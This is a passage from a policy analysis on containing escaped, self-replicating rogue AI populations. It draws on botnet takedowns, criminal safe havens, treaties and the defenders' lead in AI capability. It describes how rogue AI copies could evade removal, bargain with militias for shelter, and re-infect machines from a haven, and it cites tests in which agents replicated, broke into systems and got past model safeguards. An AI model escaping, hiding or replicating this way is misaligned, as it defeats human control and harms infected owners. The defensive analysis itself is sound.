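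Emotet was back by mid-November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing a new version on machines it already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown that began in October 2020, when Microsoft sued its operators. Microsoft soon reported that it had disabled 94% of the botnet's critical servers. The Emotet uninstall seems to have worked very well on the machines it reached, but it did not remove TrickBot, which could install Emotet again.

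PlugX is malware that the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to adapt for spying. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found its command server in September 2023 and that French police controlled the infrastructure by July 2024. This version had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia knew how to send that command, but in most countries it is a crime for a private company to alter strangers' computers without permission.

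The FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. The Justice Department obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, probably because each could last only 14 days. Owners learned of the deletion afterwards from their internet providers. The FBI had not warned them because the hackers might have adapted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

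The PlugX clean-up was careful but slow. In the 11 months between Sekoia's discovery and the first American warrant, a population that doubled only once a month would have grown about 2,000-fold. This version of PlugX spread on USB sticks, and the command could not clean sticks that were not plugged in.

Operation Endgame is a continuing campaign against malware that gives ransomware gangs and other criminals their first access to a computer. It first struck in May 2024 and has had four large phases since.

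| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seven kinds of malware, including Qakbot, DanaBot and TrickBot | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC and Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC | 235 | 257 |

The May 2025 figures come from *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025), the November 2025 figures from Eurojust, and the June 2026 figures from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). The latest figures come from *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026), which also reports that police cleaned 681 websites infected with Gootloader. In June they had cleaned nearly 15,000 websites that were spreading SocGholish, according to *Operation Endgame Disrupts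 SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* (Hackread, 2026).

Some malware returns after a takedown. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced in 2023 that authorities were deleting Qakbot from victims' computers, but they targeted it again in May 2025. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* notes that DanaBot resurfaced within months of the May 2025 action. Police targeted StealC in June 2026 and found another 102 servers to dismantle in November.

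Repeated strikes still cost criminals money and protect victims, but the pace would be far too slow to contain a population that grows by itself. The phases are five to seven months apart. If a population doubled every 30 days, it would grow 32-fold in five months, so each strike would have to remove 97% of the copies to keep the population level. If it doubled every four days, no realistic strike at that interval would be enough.

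BadBox mostly infects cheap Android television boxes, often before anyone buys them. It grew from 74,000 devices in 2023 to more than ten million in 2025, according to *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026). German law requires internet providers with over 100,000 customers to redirect BadBox traffic to a government server, The Record reports. *BadBox malware*, an article on the technology news site it-daily, notes that this protects the devices only while the redirection continues. Altogether, defenders cut more than 500,000 BadBox 2.0 devices, at most 5% of the total, off from their control servers, according to CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026).

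Researchers announced in November 2026, 17 months after Google's injunction, that they had disrupted BadBox 3.0. Its operators had reused a network from version 2.0 under a new name and set up several backup sources for the malware. Zorz reports that the researchers advise owners to retire a device that behaves strangely.

Defenders had more success against related botnets when they found a chokepoint. In *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, Krebs (2026) describes how Google cut ties with a Chinese manufacturer that had shipped infected boxes, and took legal action to remove its domains and servers. Krebs also says the Kimwolf botnet broke into much smaller pieces after researchers publicised the weakness it used to spread and dozens of companies fixed it. The fix did not require anyone to access home devices.

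### What would carry over to AI agents

These takedowns relied on something the infected machines shared. Copies that carry their own weights, like those in the Palisade trial, need no command server, so there may be nothing equivalent to seize. Courts could still help take down anything the copies did share, such as a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used, or a powerful machine that ran the model for several weaker ones.

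A delete command would also be hard to find. Emotet and PlugX ran commands from whoever controlled their servers, but rogue copies may not accept orders from anyone. Investigators would then have to get into each machine separately and remove the copy. Copies on rented machines are easier to remove, since a court can order an unwilling hosting firm to close the account.

The owners' innocence does not necessarily prevent a legal takedown, at least in the United States, since the owners of the computers in the PlugX operation were innocent too. Deleting a copy safely is the greater difficulty. PlugX created much the same files everywhere, so the FBI could test one command and use it thousands of times. An AI agent may have changed different things on each machine, so a clean-up that worked on one could damage another. Investigators would also have to avoid deleting an open-weight model that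 the owner had downloaded on purpose.

The 2016 amendment may not cover a rogue population released by accident. Its five-district provision applies to investigations of a crime that requires someone to intentionally break into a computer or send harmful code. If a careless instruction set off the population, perhaps nobody committed that crime. A judge might still approve a warrant while investigators looked for a culprit, since the rule requires an investigation, not a conviction. No court has decided such a case. The Dutch power has a similar weakness because it applies only to devices that a suspect is using. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by letting courts authorise removal whenever software is spreading without permission, whoever started it.

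Rogue AIs could also recover from a takedown differently than criminals do. Emotet returned because people who wanted it back were still free. A rogue population might have no such people behind it, so removing every copy could be more permanent. But a partial takedown could be much less effective, because any surviving copy could rebuild the population without waiting for a gang to reorganise. If a takedown removed 99% of the copies and the rest doubled every four days, the population would be back to its old size in 27 days.

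### Machines in other countries

Police generally need another state's consent to enforce the law on its territory. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, lets investigators access data stored abroad if the data are public or someone with the authority to disclose them agrees. It does not give investigators a general right to delete software from foreign computers.

Whichever country attempted a takedown, most copies of a rogue AI would probably be outside its borders. Fewer than 3% of the 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet were in the United States. PlugX turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*, but the American warrants covered only computers in the United States. Sekoia designed its clean-up so that each country could decide whether to allow the command on its territory.

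In the Emotet operation, police partly avoided the problem by changing files only on servers in their own jurisdictions, and computers elsewhere downloaded the changed files. That still altered machines abroad, and it would not work on AI copies that did not download updates from a central source. Seizing domains is simpler, because one registry controls every name with a given ending. The registry for .com is American, so a US court can take away a .com domain wherever its owner lives. For everything else, investigators need help from local authorities, some of whom will refuse.

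### Who would be in charge

In the United States, the FBI would probably lead the removal of rogue AIs, with the Justice Department applying for warrants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help victims and protect civilian government networks, but it has no general power to clean private computers. The military's Cyber Command can act against foreign networks, though this raises different legal questions.

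In the United Kingdom, the National Crime Agency would be the natural choice to lead a takedown, as it did for the British part of the Emotet operation. The National Cyber Security Centre could provide technical help. AISI knows more about AI agents than either, but it tests models and has no police powers.

The EU has no force of its own that could carry out a takedown. During Operation Endgame, Europol coordinated the police and Eurojust the prosecutors, but national authorities made the seizures under their own laws. Taking down a rogue population spread across ten member states could therefore require decisions from prosecutors and judges in each one. National authorities have often coordinated takedowns this way, but usually after months of preparation and against a target that changed little.

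The new AI laws mostly regulate the companies that develop models. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This would not stop copies that had their own weights.

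None of these measures makes an agency responsible for finding and removing rogue copies, so governments could spend the first days of an outbreak deciding who should act. They could prepare by naming a lead agency, drafting the warrant applications, and rehearsing a removal with the hosting firms and foreign police forces whose help they would need.

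## Safe havens and states that do not cooperate

Taking down rogue AI copies requires help from the authorities wherever the copies are running. A safe haven is a territory whose authorities will not or cannot act against the copies running there. Some governments lack the power to act, some tolerate harm as long as it falls on foreigners, and some share in the profits. Criminals already benefit from all three situations, and other governments have spent years trying to change them.

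| Why the authorities don't act | Precedent | What outside pressure achieved |
|---|---|---|
| They can't | Scam compounds in eastern Myanmar | Raids, releases and demolitions, after which the gangs moved |
| They don't mind harm done abroad | Ransomware gangs in Russia | A few arrests inside Russia, and more of people who travelled |
| The state profits | North Korea's hackers | Some frozen money, while the thefts grew |

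### Scam compounds in Myanmar

Scam compounds are guarded sites where gangs, often using trafficked workers, defraud people around the world online. Many are in eastern Myanmar, much of which is controlled by armed groups. ABC News' *International criminal groups use technology to expand in, beyond Asia* (2026) reports a UN estimate that scams cost victims in the wider region between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025.

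In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several towns across the border. More than 7,000 people came out of the compounds in the following weeks, but many sites kept operating with generators and satellite internet. In October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected compounds.

Myanmar's military government announced in July 2026 that it had demolished 69 scam buildings in Shwe Kokko, a notorious scam hub. Residents dismissed this as political theatre, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*. The same outlet's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reports that by September a militia called the Karen National Army was moving scam operators from Shwe Kokko under armed escort to a new complex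 in an area where another armed group, the Karen National Union, operates. The Union had banned scam sites from its territory but could not stop the militia from building one.

The Union is a clear example of an authority that can't act. The military government is a less clear example because its allies make money from the compounds. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a government is too weak to help or has been paid not to.

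AsiaOne's *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026) reports the UN crime office's conclusion that pressure had "displaced but not dismantled" the scam industry. Gangs have moved to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa, which the office calls "jurisdiction shopping". They have to move workers, guards and equipment, but a rogue AI would only have to send a file to a place with suitable processors. The 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade tests would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second.

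### Ransomware gangs in Russia

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Russia has the police and surveillance powers to stop the gangs on its territory, but it has mostly left them alone as long as they attack only foreigners. After a Russian court imprisoned a security officer for taking bribes from cybercriminals, *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Messieh, 2024) interpreted the case as a sign of how much the Kremlin wanted to preserve its "cybercrime protection racket" rather than the start of a crackdown.

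Diplomatic pressure worked once, briefly, in January 2022, when Russia's security service detained 14 suspected members of a gang called REvil after requests from the United States. The cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In 2025 a Russian court convicted four of the men and released them because they had already served their time.

Foreign police now have to wait for suspects in Russia to travel abroad before they can arrest them. The United States extradited three Russians accused of cybercrime between June and early September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). But such arrests have become relatively rare, according to Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*. This tactic would be useless against a rogue AI, because a copy on a Russian server need never leave the country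 and can't be imprisoned.

Ukraine shows how much a willing host government helps. In November 2026 its police, working with the FBI, carried out 66 searches and arrested four suspected leaders of a gang that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the gang had at least 27 members, from countries including Russia and Kazakhstan, and belonged to a wider network across eight jurisdictions. So even a successful operation in a cooperative country left most of the gang's members free.

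### North Korea's state hackers

North Korea is the clearest example of a state that profits from cybercrime, because it employs the hackers. Their earnings help fund its nuclear weapons programme, despite heavy UN sanctions meant to cut off that funding. In 2016 they tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. In 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange.

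Sanctions may have encouraged the thefts by leaving North Korea's government few legal ways to earn foreign money. Pressure has done more to reduce what the hackers can keep than to stop them from stealing. It has worked best on companies and helpers outside North Korea, such as stablecoin issuers and the Americans who kept laptops at home for North Korean IT workers.

### Which states might shelter a rogue AI

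Mittelsteadt and colleagues, in their March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, argue that weak states would be the most likely hosts. Rogue agents could offer corrupt officials, militias or criminal groups a share of their revenue in return for a safe place to run, as scam gangs do in Myanmar. They wouldn't need the national government's agreement if another group controlled the area. Eventually they might undermine the local authorities and become what the report calls "digital warlords".

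A powerful rival of the United States could offer rogue AI agents much more, including equipment, supply networks and military protection. But it would also have more to lose, because the agents might turn on it and other countries might threaten it to make it shut them down. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore think such partnerships are generally less likely, with possible exceptions for pariah states such as North Korea.

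They call all of this highly speculative and set out three conditions that an agent would have to meet:

- It would need to be much better at negotiating and manipulating people than it would need to be just to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.
- It might have to pose as a human group or recruit human partners, because few officials would trust an AI that nobody controlled.
- It would have to resist attempts to take it over or copy it, which major powers would probably prefer to making a deal with it.

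The last condition is a strong reason to doubt that a capable state would host a rogue AI for long. If North Korea found useful agents on its territory, it would try to make them obey. If it succeeded, the agents would stop being a rogue population and become a North Korean weapon, which would be dangerous for other reasons.

These conditions are less of an obstacle to a population that only wants to be left alone. A copy that rents an ordinary server in a country with overworked police doesn't have to negotiate with anyone or reveal what it is. It gets the same protection as any other customer whose crimes nobody investigates. The agents need diplomatic skill only if they want something conspicuous, such as their own data centre.

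### Where the chips and power are

A safe haven can host only as many copies as its computers can run. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI supercomputers counted by Epoch AI, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. The count covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, but Myanmar and North Korea surely have very few. The United States also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to either country or to Russia.

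A site in a militia's territory with 1,000 H100s could run up to 31 copies of a stolen leading model, if each copy needs at least 32 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips would cost $25 million. The site would draw about a megawatt, which diesel generators could supply for around $6,500 a day, or $6.50 per chip, if fuel costs a dollar a litre. Power would therefore be a smaller problem than buying the chips and smuggling them in. A criminal partner might be able to afford the chips, since $25 million is less than 0.03% of what the region's scam victims lost in 2025.

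Satellites could probably find a larger site, such as one with the 10,000 H100s in METR's threat model, especially in an area with few other big users of electricity. Neighbouring countries could cut its power lines and cables, as Thailand did, and satellite companies could refuse it service. A population of large models in a weak state would therefore be hard for police to raid but fairly easy to find and isolate.

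For large models, China matters far more than Myanmar because it has by far the most AI chips outside the United States. Unlike the weak states that Mittelsteadt and colleagues have in mind, China checks cloud customers' identities and tightly controls its networks, so it could probably remove copies from its data centres if it wanted to. But it might find them late, keep the discovery secret or disagree with other countries about what to do.

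Location matters much less for small models. The same 1,000-chip site could run hundreds of small copies, and a few racks in an ordinary office could run dozens. Copies on television boxes would need no dedicated site. Every country has these devices, so any place where nobody tells the owners to clean them could be a haven, including a friendly democracy with careless internet providers.

A safe haven gives the least protection to agents that use an American company's API, because the company can refuse their requests no matter which country the requests come from. Those agents would be better protected if a firm inside the haven sold anyone access to an open-weight model and ignored complaints, as some private hosts do.

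### How one haven can undo everyone else's work

Suppose defenders everywhere except in one haven remove copies faster than they multiply. Copies in the haven keep breaking into machines elsewhere or renting them, which starts i new copies a day outside. In the growth model, the number of copies outside then changes by

dN/dt = i − (m − b)N

and settles at N = i/(m − b). It never reaches zero as long as i is above zero.

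A haven with 100 copies, each starting one copy abroad every week, would export about 14 copies a day (i). If an unopposed population doubles every four days and R outside the haven is 0.5, about 82 copies would be running outside at any time. If R is 0.9, there would be about 740. Neither number is large, but defenders could never stop working. If they stopped, the haven's exports and their descendants would grow past 100,000 copies in about six weeks.

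The same formula suggests that defenders could contain a haven without shutting it down. If they blocked 90% of the copies leaving it, the number outside would also fall by 90%, to about eight if R is 0.5. Blocking copies is much easier when the haven is a single data centre with a few network connections than when it is a large country that trades widely. The estimate also assumes that the haven doesn't grow, but a haven that earned money could buy more processors and then export more copies.

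### Why a hostile state might still help

The opposing argument is that no government would want uncontrolled agents on its territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers the security of all states. If so, Russia or China should want to remove a rogue population for their own protection, even if they would never help American police catch a hacker.

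Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs supports this argument. The gangs avoid Russian victims because they know that the police could arrest them. A state could not punish the copies of a rogue AI for attacking its hospitals, and a promise from one copy might not bind the others. The bargain that lets Russia tolerate its gangs would therefore be hard to reproduce with a rogue AI.

Shared danger doesn't guarantee cooperation. In 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine, which spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Its victims included Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Russia denied responsibility and, despite the damage at home, did not work with the other victims.

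A common interest in eradicating rogue AIs may not be enough to make states cooperate. A government might suspect that a supposed rogue AI was a rival's weapon, or that a request to inspect its servers was a pretext for spying. Each state would also prefer others to pay for the clean-up. Common interest is still a better reason to expect help from China or Russia than from places where the authorities can't act, such as eastern Myanmar. A militia commander who earns rent from a server room has little reason to care about the security of all states.

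### Cooperation in late 2026

The new UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach further than the Budapest Convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that it would give investigators a legal way to get electronic evidence from other countries and to freeze and seize criminal money there. Members would have to be able to intercept internet traffic at another member's valid request. The Budapest Convention has 82 members, but Russia never signed it. Russia proposed the UN treaty and plans to ratify it, with reservations it has not yet specified.

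The UN Cybercrime Convention is not in force. By 4 December, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the required 40 had ratified it, and the United States had not signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). In January, governments also failed to agree on rules for the members' meetings, mainly because they disagreed over the role of outside groups (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Even if it were in force, the convention would mainly help investigators collect evidence and money. A state that didn't want to remove AI copies from its territory could still find reasons to delay.

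Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

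Fast incident reports could help other countries act sooner against an escaped agent. But the published aims mostly concern the companies that build AI and don't commit any government to remove copies from its territory. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, whose cooperation would matter most for large models, but not Myanmar or North Korea.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, replicate and try to seize control from humans. This is close to a description of a rogue AI population. A second version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. These documents are good evidence that Beijing takes the problem seriously, but they are guidance for Chinese developers and contain no commitments to other governments.

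Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on deterrence more than on agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that made a reckless bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert interference with the model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists to some extent, and that states could make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and being more open about their data centres.

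The threat of sabotage could make a loss of control less likely if it discouraged the riskiest projects. It would do much less after an escape, because it can deter a government with plans to protect but not copies scattered across thousands of machines. Rivals could threaten a state that knowingly hosted a rogue AI, but threats would not help if the state was unable to remove it. The threat could also make things worse, since a government that expected sabotage might hide an escape instead of warning everyone.

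Another part of the proposal, keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, is more useful here. Better records of where chips go would make it harder to build a haven for large models, and rival powers could cooperate on this even if they trust each other on little else. Such records would do little about small models, which can run on hardware that nobody tracks.

Governments would also need a quick way to talk. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their crisis hotline to cover serious cyber incidents, but the Kremlin said in November 2024 that the line was not in use. Two governments that wanted to remove the same rogue AI could lose days establishing that neither had launched it.

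## Stronger AI on the defenders' side

Defenders probably have better AI than the AI they would be fighting, which may give them an advantage that doesn't depend on courts, payment firms or foreign governments. The capability lead is how far the defenders' best models are ahead of the models that rogue agents run on. Its value depends on its size and on whether defenders can use it to fix machines and remove rogue copies.

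### Why rogue agents would probably have worse models

Rogue AIs would most likely be copies of open-weight models, because AI companies guard their best weights and one copy of a stolen leading model may need at least 32 linked H100s. Even strong open-weight models need much less hardware. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up all the memory of two H100s, so a copy would need at least three.

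A rogue population would also have trouble keeping up with the defenders' models. Training a leading model takes a vast number of processors working closely together, which copies scattered over rented and hijacked machines don't have. The copies might improve a little by leaving each other notes, as the small models in Anthropic's tests did, but otherwise their abilities would stay about the same while the defenders' models improved.

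Rogue AIs could catch up by adopting newer open weights. Each copy would have to download a large file, get the new model working and give it the old instructions, which the new model might refuse to follow. Refusals are a weak barrier at the moment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Britain's AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of other open-weight models.

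### How far open-weight models trail

The latest general estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It found that a proprietary model had matched the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which matters more here. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's comparison for Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out later, and early test results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) suggested that Kimi might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. The current lag may therefore be somewhat shorter.

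Three other estimates from this year fall in a similar range. They come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
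| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity through most of 2025, and its latest figure is lower. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, which is shorter than its estimate for this spring.

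### Converting the lag into ability

A lag in months means little unless we know how fast models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If rogue agents are L months behind, the defenders' models can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

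2^(L/3.6)

| Lag | When it might apply | How many times longer the defenders' tasks can be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The best open-weight model, general ability | 1.8 |
| 6 months | The best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 3.2 |
| 12 months | A small model on a home computer's GPU | 10 |
| 18 months | A population that started 6 months behind and hasn't upgraded for a year | 32 |

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's tasks, so an agent six months behind would reach about eight and a half. The third row uses an older Epoch AI finding, from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the best models within a year. The populations that are hardest to cut off from compute may therefore be the least capable.

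The same lag creates a larger gap in capabilities when progress is faster. Mozilla calculated that a lag of 4.4 months made only a 1.74-fold difference in time horizons, because the closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months in its data. With METR's newer figure for the doubling time, the difference is 2.3-fold. Progress may speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because AI was doing AI research. If the pace of progress doubles and the lag stays the same, the difference is squared. The lag might not stay the same, since companies that release open weights can also use AI for research.

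A 3.2-fold difference in task length does not mean defenders would win 3.2 times as often, because METR's tasks have no opponent. Many of the tasks also involve writing software whose answers a program can check, and models do worse when a task needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Deciding whether an odd-looking customer is a rogue copy also takes judgement. And if a rogue population can already copy itself, a longer time horizon for the defenders' AI does not remove that ability.

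The true lead could be bigger than these figures suggest. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

However, many defenders don't use the best models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. That model was four to seven months behind the leading ones on cybersecurity, so the attackers probably had the better model in the best-documented break-in by AI agents.

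### Finding and fixing flaws first

The most developed way for defenders to use stronger AI is to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for AI systems that do this without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

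Anthropic's Project Glasswing was much larger. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it for defensive use instead (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

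The defenders' head start was short. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Less than five months after Glasswing began, anyone could therefore download a model that builds complete cyberattacks by itself.

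Finding a software flaw doesn't protect a machine until the fix reaches it. Publishing the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues tested this with the AI model GLM-5.3 and the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before sending them to users. Using only information that was public at the time, the model produced a working attack on each of six Firefox versions. Preparation cost more than $100,000, after which each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending.

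The researchers chose the targets and built the test environment, so a rogue agent would have to do more by itself. But the speed is worrying compared with how long people take to install fixes. Most owners of machines vulnerable to the Code Red worm took 16 days to install the fix. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even this may be too slow.

Some devices rarely get updates. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* points to old security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls, which their owners often don't know they have. Unbranded television boxes are worse, because some arrive already infected. For these devices, a better model only helps defenders find more flaws, and nobody will fix them.

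If copies choose targets at random, R is proportional to the share of machines still open to attack. If R starts at 3 and copies rely on a single flaw, owners must fix it on more than two-thirds of machines to bring R below 1. An agent that can use many flaws, as the Toronto worm did, makes this much harder. Suppose every machine has five flaws, any one of which would let a copy in, and each has a 90% chance of being fixed. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of machines are then safe, so R falls to 1.2 and the population keeps growing. Raising the chance to 95% makes 77% of machines safe and brings R down to about 0.7, so the population shrinks.

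### What happens when both sides invest more

Attackers will use AI to look for flaws too, so whether stronger AI helps defenders depends on which side gains more when both search harder. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that the advantage can shift from one side to the other. In simple models of land invasions and of cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

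In a land war, a small defending army leaves gaps in a long border, and a larger attacking army can exploit more of them. Once the defenders have enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defenders more than the attackers. Software has a similar limit because a program contains a finite number of flaws. Once the defenders have found and fixed nearly all of them, attackers have few left to exploit.

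A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders independently find and fix each one with probability d. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is then

100 × a(1 − d)

If both sides search equally hard, d equals a. If the defenders put in three times as much effort, the share of flaws they miss is the cube of the share the attackers miss, so 1 − d = (1 − a)³.

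| Share of flaws that attackers find | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, defenders search three times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 19 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 1 | Almost none |

If attackers and defenders put in equal effort, the danger to defenders grows until each side finds half the flaws. If defenders have a lead, the danger peaks at a lower level and earlier, when attackers find a quarter of the flaws, but the dangerous early stage remains. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing show that AI is finding flaws faster than people could. Nobody knows how many remain, so we can't tell whether the danger has peaked for widely used software. New code also adds flaws, which could keep the number of flaws high.

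The calculation counts a flaw as closed only when the fix is installed. On a device that never gets updates, d is zero, and the number of usable flaws rises with a. Better AI on both sides would therefore tend to protect well-maintained computers and leave neglected ones easier to attack. This would push a rogue population towards cameras and television boxes, where copies would have less computing power but fewer people would be trying to remove them.

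Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument might also apply to finding copies. Monitoring at a few hosting firms would mostly drive copies elsewhere, but monitoring at nearly every firm would leave them few places to run. However, a border has a known length, while the number of places where a small model can run is growing. If suitable machines spread faster than defenders extend their monitoring, defenders might never reach the later stage that favours them.

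### Hunting copies

A good model could make it much faster to investigate suspicious accounts. In the earlier example, an imperfect detector flagged about 100,000 customers, and checking them took 25 person-years. AISI puts the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 at about $15 per task on cybersecurity tasks that the model always solved. If checking an account cost the same, checking all 100,000 would cost about $1.5 million. People earning $50 an hour would cost about $2.5 million, so the model would save a modest amount of money. It would save far more time, because thousands of instances could work at once and finish within days.

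AI could also help link break-ins at different victims. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants saw a key need to establish who was behind the attack. A model that could read the records of hundreds of victims might detect far sooner than human investigators that the same agents were responsible.

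Better models would not fill the gaps in those records. An AI can't read logs that a hosting firm never kept, and it can't look inside customers' machines if the firm isn't allowed to. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, because a large hosting firm could copy a successful detection system overnight, but a hospital may have nobody to install it.

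### Misleading hostile agents

Agents base their decisions partly on what they read, so defenders can try to mislead them with false information or instructions. Decoys are the best-tested example. A stronger model could build more convincing decoys and change them as the agents learned.

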